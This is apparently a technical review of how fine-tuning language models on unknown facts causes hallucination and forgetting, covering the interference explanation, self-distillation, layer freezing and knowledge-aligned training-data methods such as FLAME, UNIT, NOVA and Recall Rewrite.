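A fact can be a poor training example even if it appeared in the model's pretraining data. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compared training on popular facts with training on obscure ones, all of them true. In its most controlled experiment, the answer to every training question was USA, soccer or actor. The popular half included questions about the sport of Matty Blair and the occupation of Vanessa Angel, while the obscure half included the same questions about Patrick Edema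 and Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had other answers, so a model couldn't score by repeating those three.

The model trained on the popular half got 44.5% right, and the model trained on the obscure half got 37.4%. The base model, given only the questions, got 20.1%. Training on obscure facts still helped, probably by teaching the model how to answer, but it helped less than training on popular facts. The two trained models were about equal on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the model trained on popular facts did better on the less popular ones.

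On history exam questions, Llama 2 7B scored 61.4% after training on the half of the training data most familiar to it, 55.6% after training on the least familiar half, and 58.8% after training on everything. Adding the less familiar half lowered the score, even though it doubled the data. On two sets of short questions, training on a random half worked nearly as well as training on the popular half, which suggests that including some well-known facts can offset much of the harm from obscure ones.

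Ghosal and colleagues also ran a simulation with controlled pretraining. The model could recite every fact in the form it had first seen, yet fine-tuning on the least popular facts left it about 10 points less accurate than fine-tuning on the most popular. More pretraining narrowed the gap. This fits the poor results from WeaklyKnown facts in the PaLM experiment and suggests that fine-tuning on weakly stored facts can do harm, as fine-tuning on missing facts can.

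The popular half of a dataset may contain many facts that a model knows only partly, since HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts together made up 47% of EntityQuestions for PaLM 2-S. This could explain why the two studies seem to disagree about the best examples, with the most familiar facts doing well in one and only moderately in the other.

### How far the result carries over

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, but others have since found the same effect in other models. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts kept out of training peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out, accuracy ended at 96%.

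Fifty epochs is far longer than most developers train. The Tülu 3 team trained for two, although InstructGPT's supervised stage lasted 16 and LIMA's 15. But the harm from unknown facts can appear after a single epoch, as Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, then used SFT to train it to answer questions. When every birth year in the SFT data belonged to one of the 1,000 people left out of that pretraining, the model's accuracy on birth years it had learned earlier was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when all the SFT facts were known.

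Those figures are for three epochs, but accuracy also fell by about half, on average across the four kinds of fact, after one, five or twenty epochs. In a model with 32 billion parameters, one epoch cut accuracy by 74%. Accuracy on real questions from EntityQuestions fell too, though much less.

The kind of facts that were unknown mattered more than their overall share. When the SFT data still contained some known birth years, accuracy fell slowly at first, and sharply only when unknown ones dominated. When Dang and colleagues removed the known birth years, even a few unknown ones did severe damage. This may be why early stopping worked so well for PaLM 2-S, whose training sets mixed known and unknown examples of every kind of fact. However, the comparison replaces useful examples with unknown ones, so part of the measured loss may come from the missing examples.

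Another limit is that all these experiments used short answers. Ordinary instruction data also contain facts, usually in longer responses. Kaplan and colleagues found a modest loss of accuracy on known facts when they trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Accuracy ended 2.6 points below where it had started and 7.4 points below the best level reached in any of their runs. In fine-tuning experiments with long answers, Becker and colleagues also found that models made more false claims when the training answers went beyond what the base model knew.

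Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because it doesn't change when a model switches from saying "I don't know" to inventing an answer. It works fairly well in the PaLM experiment because the models never abstained, so every wrong answer was a false statement. The drop in accuracy also came from questions that the base model could at least sometimes answer.

Training a model on new facts can greatly reduce how often it declines to answer. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B on 21,036 questions. The original model declined to answer 3,189 of them. It declined 758 after training on one new fact and none after training on ten. In some runs with ten new facts, the model also gave the same answer, the French town of Alençon, 9,393 times, while the original model's most frequent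 answer came up 661 times. These are extreme cases, because the learning rate was high and the training sets were sometimes tiny, but an accuracy score alone would not have shown the loss of refusals.

### Fine-tuning to add knowledge

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own documentation, hoping it will learn their products. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, tested this with the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. The model answered about 82% of the test questions correctly, though nearly half of those correct answers included extra details. The test questions closely resembled the training questions, so this result is weak evidence that the model had learned the library.

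The researchers then picked 39 function and parameter names from the training data and put them through four tests, dropping any name as soon as it failed one.

| Test | Names with an obvious meaning, such as "add_data" | Other names, such as "test_cache" |
|---|---|---|
| Names tested | 23 | 16 |
| Describe what it does | 20 passed | 3 passed |
| Name it from a description | 9 | 0 |
| Pick it out among similar names | 1 | 0 |
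| Compare it with a familiar tool | 0 | 0 |

The model could describe a function mainly when the function's name made its purpose obvious. It also made confident mistakes about the product. For example, when asked whether Lamini could process audio and video, it answered yes, but according to the reference answer, the library wasn't designed to process video. The dataset was small and the training short, and the study didn't measure whether the model forgot older facts. The study does show that a model can do well on familiar questions with little knowledge of the subject.

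More intensive training can make a model memorise new facts, but it can also harm the model's other abilities. In *MixSD* (2026), three Qwen3 models learned through SFT to recite 99–100% of a small set of invented facts. The table shows their average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and how often they could answer a question when the prompt contained the relevant fact among 50 others.

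| Model | General score before | General score after | Fact in the prompt, before | Fact in the prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 56.5% | 14.3% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.6% | 43.2% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.2% | 46.1% | 98% | 77% |

Mathematics scores fell furthest, perhaps because training on short answers taught the models to skip their working. On MMLU, which is closer to a test of knowledge, the two larger models lost 6 to 10 points. Before this training, all three models answered most questions correctly when the prompt supplied the relevant fact. Afterwards, the smallest model could recite nearly all the new facts from memory but could rarely use them when they were in the prompt.

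*MixSD* proposes a gentler method, in which the model generates its own training answers. Each token comes from one of two versions of the model, chosen at random. Only one version is given the new fact, so the answer stays close to the model's usual wording. With an even mix, the 8B model learned 97% of the facts and kept its general score, but the 1.7B model's general score still fell by 16 points.

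Some evidence favors SFT. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three models on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, after their pretraining had ended. SFT on other questions about those events gave 81–88% accuracy, compared with 65–75% when the prompt included retrieved passages. But the fine-tuned models had an added component that could only choose among four options, and they had practised on thousands of similar questions, while the models given retrieved passages had no such training. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned to recognise a correct option in addition to learning the facts. The study also didn't measure whether fine-tuning damaged older knowledge.

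Developers who want to change how a model answers should preferably train it on facts it already knows at least partly, and stop when accuracy peaks on questions left out of the training data. This won't add much knowledge, because early stopping avoids the damage by ending training before the model learns most of the new facts. When a product must get certain facts right, supplying the relevant document with each question is usually better, and it also makes the facts easier to correct.

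Developers who still need the facts in the weights can reduce the damage by mixing in known ones. When Pletenev and colleagues added ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones, the share of questions on which the model got worse fell from 23.5% to 14.9%, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts instead of 98%. Dang and colleagues had more success by putting the known facts last. When these made up the final 20% of the data, accuracy on older facts came close to that of a model trained only on known ones. Developers who try this should use reworded questions to check that the model still knows the new facts after the last stage. They should also test older facts of the same kind and count how often the model still declines to answer.

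## Why does learning new facts damage old ones?

New facts seem to damage old ones mainly when the model represents their subjects in similar ways, so that changing the answer for one also changes the answer for the other. Kaplan and colleagues reached this conclusion by testing three competing explanations. This explanation accounts well for the loss of facts a model once knew, but it does not cover questions the model could never answer.

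### Three explanations

| Explanation | What training on new facts does | Predicted damage |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of answering | rewards an answer to every question, whether or not the model has the knowledge | about the same whatever the new facts look like |
| Lack of room | fills limited storage and displaces older facts | spread over all old facts, growing with the number of new ones |
| Interference | changes internal representations that new and old facts share | concentrated on old facts that resemble the new ones |

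The habit explanation extends the imitation argument to facts the model knows. If SFT teaches a model to answer without using its knowledge, the model may do so even when it knows the answer. The second explanation, overwriting, is most plausible for a small model pretrained on a very large dataset. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that such a model might be unable to learn new facts without losing old ones.

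More than one explanation could be true, but their predictions differ enough to test them against each other. Kaplan and colleagues separately varied the number of new facts and how closely they resembled known ones, while keeping the question format and training method the same.

### Invented places and random identifiers

Every new fact in the experiment placed an invented location in a real country. For half of the experiment, the researchers split real place names into tokens and recombined them into names such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. For the other half, they used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on between a thousand and a million of these facts and measured how far its accuracy on held-out known facts fell from its peak.

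In every run, the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90% of the known questions in its training data correctly. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell by 39 percentage points with a million invented names, but by between 0 and 4 points with random identifiers, however many it learned.

The researchers also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of an invented name with tokens from identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal representation of each kind of name, which is a long list of numbers the model computes as it reads, with its representations of real cities. They measured the resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

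| Name of the new place | Similarity to real cities before training | Points lost after learning 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| invented name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| invented name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more a new name resembled real cities to the model, the more damage it did to old facts. The country paired with the name hardly mattered. In runs with a million facts, the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones or with random labels. Scores on old facts still fell by 38 to 41 points when the new names were invented place names, and by about 4 points when they were identifiers.

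These results are strong evidence that lack of room didn't cause this particular loss, since the model learned a million identifiers with little damage. Room could still matter in other cases, because this experiment may never have come close to filling the model. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million answers amount to less than 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights.

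It is also unclear what kind of resemblance causes the damage. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as semantic, but "Bergadena" both sounds like a city and shares pieces of spelling with real names. They did not test names that seem like places but share no tokens with real ones.

### How a new fact changes an old answer

To explain why overlap matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, a table of numbers that turns a representation of a subject into scores for possible answers. Suppose that each subject x has a representation kₓ, called its key, and that each answer y has a direction u_y. The memory W adds together one product for every stored fact:

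W = Σₓ u_f(x) kₓᵀ

Here f(x) is the stored answer for x. To answer a question about x, the model computes a score for every candidate y and chooses the highest:

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

The keys of different subjects partly overlap, so each stored fact contributes a little to the scores for other subjects. Normally the right answer still has the highest score. Its margin is the difference between that score and the next highest.

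SFT adds new facts to the same memory. One training step on a new subject j with the answer a changes W by

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_jᵀ

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and ū is the average answer direction, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives to each answer. If the model already gives a nearly all the probability, u_a and ū are almost equal and the step changes little.

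The step also changes the scores for an old subject h. The change in the score of answer y is

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

The angle brackets measure how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The first bracket depends on the answers and sets the size of the change. The second measures the overlap between the new and old subjects, which determines how much of that change affects the old fact.

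Suppose that the model gives Italy a score of 10 and Greece a score of 9 when asked which country Milan is in. Training then teaches it that a new place is in Greece, which raises the score of Greece for that place by 1.2. With invented numbers for the overlap, and ignoring any change in the score for Italy, the effect on Milan is:

| New fact | Overlap with Milan | New score for Greece when asked about Milan | Answer for Milan |
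|---|---|---|---|
| Bergadena is in Greece | 0.9 | 9 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 10.08 | Greece |
| Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece | 0.1 | 9 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 9.12 | Italy |

Training on either fact pushes the model equally hard towards answering "Greece", but only the first affects its answer about Milan enough to change it, even though nothing in the training data mentioned Milan.

With many new facts, the pushes partly cancel, because they favor different countries. What remains is a random disturbance that grows with the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

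P(forget h) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) ), with S = M × (mean squared overlap)

Here m is the old fact's margin, M is the number of new facts and d is the length of the keys. The function g decreases as its input increases, so forgetting is more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a wider margin.

The role of the margin also fits their finding that ordinary SFT did more damage to facts the model recalls only under some prompts, since these facts presumably have narrow margins. In the earlier experiment with real facts, accuracy on these partly known facts fell from about 64% to 43%. Accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 13 points from its level before fine-tuning.

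The formula explains the order of the four kinds of name, but it fails when the measured similarities are used directly. No overlap can exceed 1, so S is at most 10,000 for ten thousand invented names. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, S is at least 202,500. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Perhaps much of the 0.45 is common to all the model's inputs and does not affect which country it outputs. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it relies on simplifications that do not hold in their experiments, such as the assumption that every new fact has a different answer.

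The researchers found that keys move during training, although the account also assumes that they stay fixed. They compared representations of known places halfway through the network, before and after training. Within the first epoch, the representations shifted by about 5% for both kinds of new fact, probably because the model was learning the question format. The shift stayed near 5% when the new facts used identifiers and grew to about 11% when they used invented names. Learning similar names therefore changes how the model represents the old places as well as its answers about them.

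### Limiting the damage by freezing weights

The language models in these experiments alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, for example from a place name to the position where the answer begins. Feed-forward layers process each token's representation separately, and earlier research found that they store many of the model's facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained one kind of layer on the same mixture of known and unknown real facts as before, while freezing the other (leaving its weights unchanged).

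| Weights that training changes | Known facts kept out of training | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| all | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| feed-forward layers only | 78.2% | 94.1% |
| attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| all, with no unknown facts in the data | 95.8% | – |

When researchers trained only a model's attention layers, it learned to answer in the right format and kept almost all its old knowledge, but it learned almost none of the new facts. When they trained smaller parts of each layer, accuracy on old facts generally fell as the model learned more new ones. Freezing parts of the model therefore protects old knowledge by preventing the model from learning new facts, which suits developers who only want to change how it answers.

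The method needs more care with larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting. The researchers got the same protection only when they trained one set of weights in each attention layer and froze everything else.

Leaving unknown facts out of the training data also avoids most of the loss, but it can make the model worse at recalling weakly known facts, which it produces only occasionally. Before training, the small model correctly answered about 15–17% of questions on these facts. This fell to about 14% after training on the full mixture and to 4–5% after training on well-known facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on well-known facts may make weakly known ones harder to retrieve.

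### Self-distillation

Developers who do want the model to learn new facts can use self-distillation. This method adds a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format. They froze a copy as the "teacher" and continued training the model on known and unknown facts together, with the loss

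L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of Σ_y t(y) ln( t(y) / p(y) )

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. At each position, t(y) is the probability the teacher assigns to token y, and p(y) is the probability the model being trained assigns to it. The sum is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The temperature τ sharpens or flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

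A model can learn a new answer while staying close to a teacher that doesn't know it, because the new answer only has to become more probable than any other. If λ and τ are both 1 and the answer is one token, the total loss for a new fact is lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of (1 + t)/2, where t is the teacher's probability for it. For example, if the teacher gives Greece 2% for Bergadena, the best value is 51%, and the other 49% stays divided among the remaining countries in the teacher's proportions. Greece is now the top answer, so the model passes the test, but ordinary SFT would have kept pushing Greece's probability towards 100%. This suggests that the model may be less certain of new facts and may get them wrong more often when it draws answers at random.

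The results compare well with those from other ways of restraining training. Each row below shows a method at the best setting the researchers found, except self-distillation, which uses their default.

| Method | Known facts kept out of training | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| penalty for moving weights away from an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| the same, weighted by each weight's estimated importance | 82.6% | 94.8% |
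| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Measured from a peak accuracy of about 93% on the known facts, self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2. It also worked in the two larger models, which retained about 95% of known facts with self-distillation and 85–86% with ordinary SFT.

Interference may explain why a penalty on probabilities works better than a penalty on weights. A weight penalty limits all changes of the same size equally, whether or not they affect a similar old fact. A penalty on probabilities discourages the model from raising the probability of Greece for places that resemble Milan. In a test with 10,000 invented names, the researchers applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, and forgetting fell from about 10 points to 3. It stayed at about 10 when they used 76 random tokens instead. Representations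 of old places also shifted by only about 5% under self-distillation, as they had with identifiers.

### Results on Alpaca

Kaplan and colleagues also tested both remedies in the Alpaca experiment described earlier. They had a larger model find examples that contained facts, turned those facts into questions, and kept a set for testing. The preference column shows how often a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, preferred the model's responses to reference responses, with ties counting as half. They measured this on 200 instructions after the fourth of five epochs.

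| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Judge's preference | Known facts, end of training | Change from the start | Distance below the best level in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 38.8% | 82.0% | – | – |
| ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points | 7.4 points |
| self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points | 1.7 points |
| attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points | 0.9 points |

Both remedies protected the known facts, and self-distillation did so without making the responses worse. The difference in preference between self-distillation and ordinary SFT is too small to be meaningful, because the same untrained model scored from 37.8% to 39.8% in repeated tests. The factual test had 229 questions, so the gap between 79.5% and 85.2% is about 13 answers.

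Stopping ordinary SFT early might have worked just as well as self-distillation. The best accuracy in any run, 86.9%, came from ordinary SFT after its third epoch, but it fell to 80.3% one epoch later. In this experiment, the advantage of self-distillation is that developers don't have to stop training at the right epoch.

### Attention to names and wording

Dang and colleagues found a different sign of damage in their experiments on invented people. The model put less attention on the person's name when it produced the first token of the answer. Attention weights add up to one across the input, so less attention to the name means more for the rest of the question. A model asked when Darreus Hsiao was born could then rely more on "when was … born" and answer with a year that would be plausible for anyone.

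The model's attention to names weakened under the same conditions that lowered its accuracy. Attention fell most when a whole type of fact was new, and it recovered when the researchers ended training with known facts. That last step helped even with a type of fact missing from the known examples, so the model was not simply relearning that type from them.

Damage also spread through the wording of questions. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and then tested them on variants about people the models knew.

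| Test question, compared with the training task | Share of tokens in common | Drop in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| same question | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| same meaning, similar wording | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| different meaning, similar wording | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| same meaning, different wording | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| different meaning, different wording | 0.52 | 5.9 |

Accuracy still fell sharply when the question asked whether the year is even, which changes the meaning but hardly changes the words. It fell much less when the question asked whether the year can "be classified under the category of odd values", which keeps the meaning but rewords the question. This fits the interference explanation, with the question's wording as another source of overlap. It also strengthens the suspicion that the damage from "Bergadena" is partly due to shared spelling.

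Weakened attention is a less convincing root cause. Dang and colleagues tested it by adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to what it was before training. The model then lost much less accuracy on the affected type of fact and on real questions from Wikidata. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to names fell further than it did without the penalty, even though accuracy was higher. An attention layer's output also depends on the feed-forward layers before it, so the penalty restrained those too.

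Other evidence points to the feed-forward layers. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, training only these layers caused the full damage, even with the attention weights unchanged. *How do language models learn facts?* studied a small model trained from scratch on invented biographies. Fine-tuning it on new people quickly destroyed its recall of old ones, but its attention patterns changed little. The same kind of loss appeared in a toy network with no attention layers. In larger models, changed representations may therefore be partly responsible for weakening attention, which in turn makes recall worse.

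### Whether the old facts are gone

A model that answers a question wrongly after fine-tuning may still store the fact in its weights. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained language model on documents about new people or products. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of old facts collapsed while the model had learned almost nothing new. Recall recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined again. The training data contained none of the old facts, so they must have remained in the weights during the collapse.

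When the new facts were about real people or products, recall of old facts kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact, and it never recovered. The paper attributes this collapse to a shift in a direction that many facts share. For real entities, the shift keeps helping the model choose the new answers, so training never reverses it.

The early collapse differs from the decline in the experiments on mixed training data, where accuracy on old facts fell as the model learned the new ones. One likely reason is that half of the training examples in those experiments were known facts, which reinforced the model's existing recall. Repeating old material helps in other settings too. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that adding pretraining data to fine-tuning greatly reduced forgetting, while *How do language models learn facts?* found that repeating old biographies prevented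 only part of the loss.

### What remains of the imitation argument

Training on random identifiers caused only a small loss of previously learned facts, which Kaplan and colleagues take as evidence against the habit explanation. Both kinds of new fact gave the model the same practice in answering questions whose answers it hadn't learned, so a general habit of answering such questions should have done equal damage. This is good evidence that the habit is not the main reason models lose facts they had already learned.

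This result does not refute the imitation argument about unknown facts, because the test covers only questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. On questions it never could answer, a model might change from "I don't know" to an invented answer without affecting the score. Kang and colleagues' models guessed more as questions became less familiar but still did well on familiar ones. That kind of guessing would leave accuracy on known facts largely intact, as training on the identifiers did.

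The habit of guessing could also depend on what a question looks like. Every identifier begins with "Loc_", so the model could learn to guess for such strings and still use its knowledge for ordinary names. As invented names become more like real ones, the two would become harder to separate and the guessing would spread to real names. This version of the habit explanation predicts the same order of damage as interference does.

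The main evidence for a broader habit comes from Gekhman and colleagues, whose models also got worse on kinds of fact that were absent from training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same kinds of fact for training and testing in all their main experiments, so their results don't directly address this finding.

However, the kinds of fact that Gekhman and colleagues kept for testing resembled some of those in the training data. The training questions included "Where was [E] founded?" and "Which country was [E] created in?", where [E] stands for a name. The test questions included "Who founded [E]?" and "Who was [E] created by?" The facts are different, but the questions share words and contain similar kinds of names, so interference through these similarities could have caused some of the damage.

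Either explanation could account for the smaller loss on kinds of fact absent from the fine-tuning data. Interference should weaken as facts become less similar to those in the data, and a habit might too. In the formula that Gekhman and colleagues fitted to their results, the benefit of learning known facts and the harm from learning unknown ones shrank by about the same amount on other kinds of question.

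The experiments on invented people suggest that known examples can limit how far the damage spreads. When Dang and colleagues made one type of fact entirely new, accuracy on the three types that still had known training examples fell by only about 3% of its previous level. Accuracy on the real questions, which had no such examples, fell by about 18%. If the model had learned a single habit of ignoring stored knowledge, accuracy should have fallen more evenly across the two groups, unless the known examples also taught the model when to use that knowledge.

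## Can the training answers be fitted to what the model already knows?

Developers can partly fit the training answers to what a model already knows. They question the base model, then rewrite or drop any target response that goes beyond what the model can recall. Models trained this way usually produce fewer false claims but also tend to give less information. In the most careful comparison so far, the model trained with the method that scored highest on factuality declined half of the requests for a biography.

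If training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess and disturbs the facts it already holds, leaving them out of the target responses should reduce both problems. This approach changes the training answers, whereas self-distillation keeps them and limits how much the model changes. Becker and colleagues call the approach knowledge-aligned SFT, and they count an example as aligned only if the base model knows everything it needs to write the response, including things the response doesn't mention. To write a haiku, for instance, a model has to know how many lines and syllables the form requires. Methods of this kind differ mainly in how they estimate what the base model knows.

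### Letting the base model write the answers

The simplest method is to have the base model write its own target responses, on the assumption that it will use facts it knows. Lin, Gao and colleagues first tried this in *FLAME* (2024) with Llama 2 7B and biographies of 500 people. The base model wrote one set of training biographies from memory and another using retrieved documents. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned models on biographies of 183 other people.

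| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| After SFT on the biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| After SFT on the biographies with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The documents made the base model's biographies far more accurate, yet the model trained on those biographies was 2.2 points less accurate than the other trained model. The gap is small, but better training data should have produced a more accurate model.

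Lin and colleagues then built a general method, also called FLAME, and tested it on Llama 2 70B. They used 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. A model sorted the prompts by whether a good answer needs facts. For prompts that don't need them, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, the human answer remained the target. For each fact-seeking prompt, the base model read five similar prompts with their human answers and wrote ten answers of its own, which became the targets.

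This raised the FActScore for biographies from 44.7 to 49.5. Wrong claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while correct ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The score rose by about three points on a second set of factual prompts and stayed the same on a third. A judge model liked the answers about as much as those of the ordinary model. Sorting the prompts helped, because the judge liked the answers slightly less when the base model had written all the targets. The base model itself, prompted with five sample biographies, still scored higher (53.1), though it made fewer correct claims. FLAME therefore recovered a little over half of the accuracy that ordinary SFT had cost. (It also has a preference stage, which comes after SFT.)

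### Removing what the model finds unlikely

Another option is to keep the human answer and cut the claims that the base model considers improbable. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, call their version UNIT. For each token in a claim, the software looks at the tokens the base model thought most likely at that point. A second model sorts these into tokens that would keep the claim's meaning, tokens that would contradict it and tokens that would do neither. The uncertainty of the claim is

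U = 1 − Πₜ [ sₜ / (sₜ + cₜ) ]

where sₜ is the total probability of the tokens that keep the meaning, cₜ is the total for those that contradict it, and the product runs over all tokens in the claim. Suppose that the claim is "The bridge opened in 1931" and that, at the year, the base model gives 30% to 1931, 60% to other years and 10% to words that would begin a different kind of statement. The fraction for that token is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. If it is close to 1 for every other token, U is about 0.67. Leaving out the last 10% means that doubt about the wording doesn't count as doubt about the fact.

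UNIT removes the quarter of claims with the highest uncertainty, and a language model joins the rest into a fluent answer. Wu and colleagues tested this on 16 combinations of model and training data. The share of true claims rose in all 16, both for biographies and on WildHalu, a test of questions about real people, places, products and other subjects, many without a Wikipedia page. On the full set of long, specialised answers, the share for biographies rose from 50% to 71% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 50% to 54% with Qwen 2.5 14B. GPT-4o judged the Llama models less informative after the cut in every case. But it was instructed to ignore whether statements were true, so losing an invented detail counted against a model as much as losing a real one.

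The threshold removes a quarter of the claims however much the base model knows, which is too many for a model that knows a lot and too few for one that knows little. A second version of UNIT keeps the training answers whole and ends them with a list of the claims the model is unsure of. Models learned to write such lists, but the lists separated false claims from true ones barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy mostly between 50% and 55%. The uncertainty score is itself a rough guide to truth, since its balanced accuracy rarely got above 65% even with the best possible threshold.

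A third option is to drop whole examples. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, have the base model answer each prompt several times. An example counts as familiar if the answers agree with each other and many of them mean the same as the target response. Their filter, NOVA, ranks the examples by familiarity and by another model's quality ratings, averages the two ranks, and keeps the top 5–15%.

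Llama 3 8B had a FActScore of 50.3 for biographies after training on the best 5% of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples, compared with 42.4 after training on all 52,002. It never refused, and its biographies didn't get shorter. However, three existing filters that ignore familiarity reached 47.9 to 48.2 with the same number of examples, so most of the gain seems to come from using a small, well-chosen dataset. Familiarity adds about two points, or about three on a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. Selecting for familiarity alone raised the FActScore on that version from 50.5 to 55.6, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 64.6 to 48.6. The most familiar examples may be too simple to teach a model much about following instructions.

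*PRISM*, a paper by other researchers, reran NOVA. The average score on three factual tests rose by 0.3 and 1.9 points for two Qwen 3 models and fell by 4.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. All three tests supplied a reference text, so they mostly measure how well a model uses that text, and the results don't contradict those for biographies. PRISM's own method keeps the training answers unchanged but adds a penalty to the loss when the model becomes very confident of a target token in a sentence labelled as poorly supported. This raised the same average by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

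### Questioning the model about each fact

A more direct way to test what a model knows is to ask it questions, as Meta did for Llama 3. Meta's principle was that later training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 reads a passage from its pretraining data and writes a factual question about it. It answers the question several times, then judges whether the answers are informative and whether they agree with the passage. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the target response for that question. Meta considered this method practical enough to use but published no experiment that isolates its effect, so the paper doesn't show how well it works.

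Recall Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues introduced, applies the same kind of questioning to every claim in an existing answer. One of their prompts, also from Open Assistant, asks what dark matter is. The human answer includes the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The method handles this claim in five steps:

1. GPT-5 mini, the teacher model, splits the answer into claims and sets aside any that need no special knowledge, such as opinions.
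2. It writes five questions that test the claim without giving the answer away. One asks roughly what percentage of the matter in the known universe is dark matter.
3. The base model answers each question twice, which gives ten answers.
4. The teacher marks each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither.
5. The claim stays if at least two of the five questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.

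All ten answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the claim failed. The teacher deleted it and kept the rest of the answer. The claim is true, but Recall Rewrite removes any claim that the model can't recall.

The table compares this claim with two from an answer about the capital of Poland. The count of two to four questions is calculated from the number of answers.

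| Claim | Supporting answers | Contradicting answers | Questions with a supporting answer | Questions with a contradicting answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter is about 85% of matter | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | removed |
| Warsaw became the capital in 1596 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | removed |
| The capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 | 4 | 0 | 2–4 | 0 | kept |

The rule requires support from two questions in case one hints at its own answer, and it allows two contradictions in case a question is ambiguous. It can still misjudge claims. The only new information in the first Warsaw claim was the year, which the base model gave correctly in nine of its ten answers. But the questions also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one, so the claim failed. The second Warsaw claim contains nearly the same information but passed because its questions happened to mention Kraków.

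Across the dataset, the base model Qwen 3 4B could recall 79% of the claims that required knowledge. The teacher removed the other 21%, usually with small edits. In an answer about woodchucks, for example, "one pound" of vegetation a day became "a modest amount". The teacher replaced 302 of the 3,467 answers with a fixed refusal because it judged that too little information remained.

### The methods on the same data

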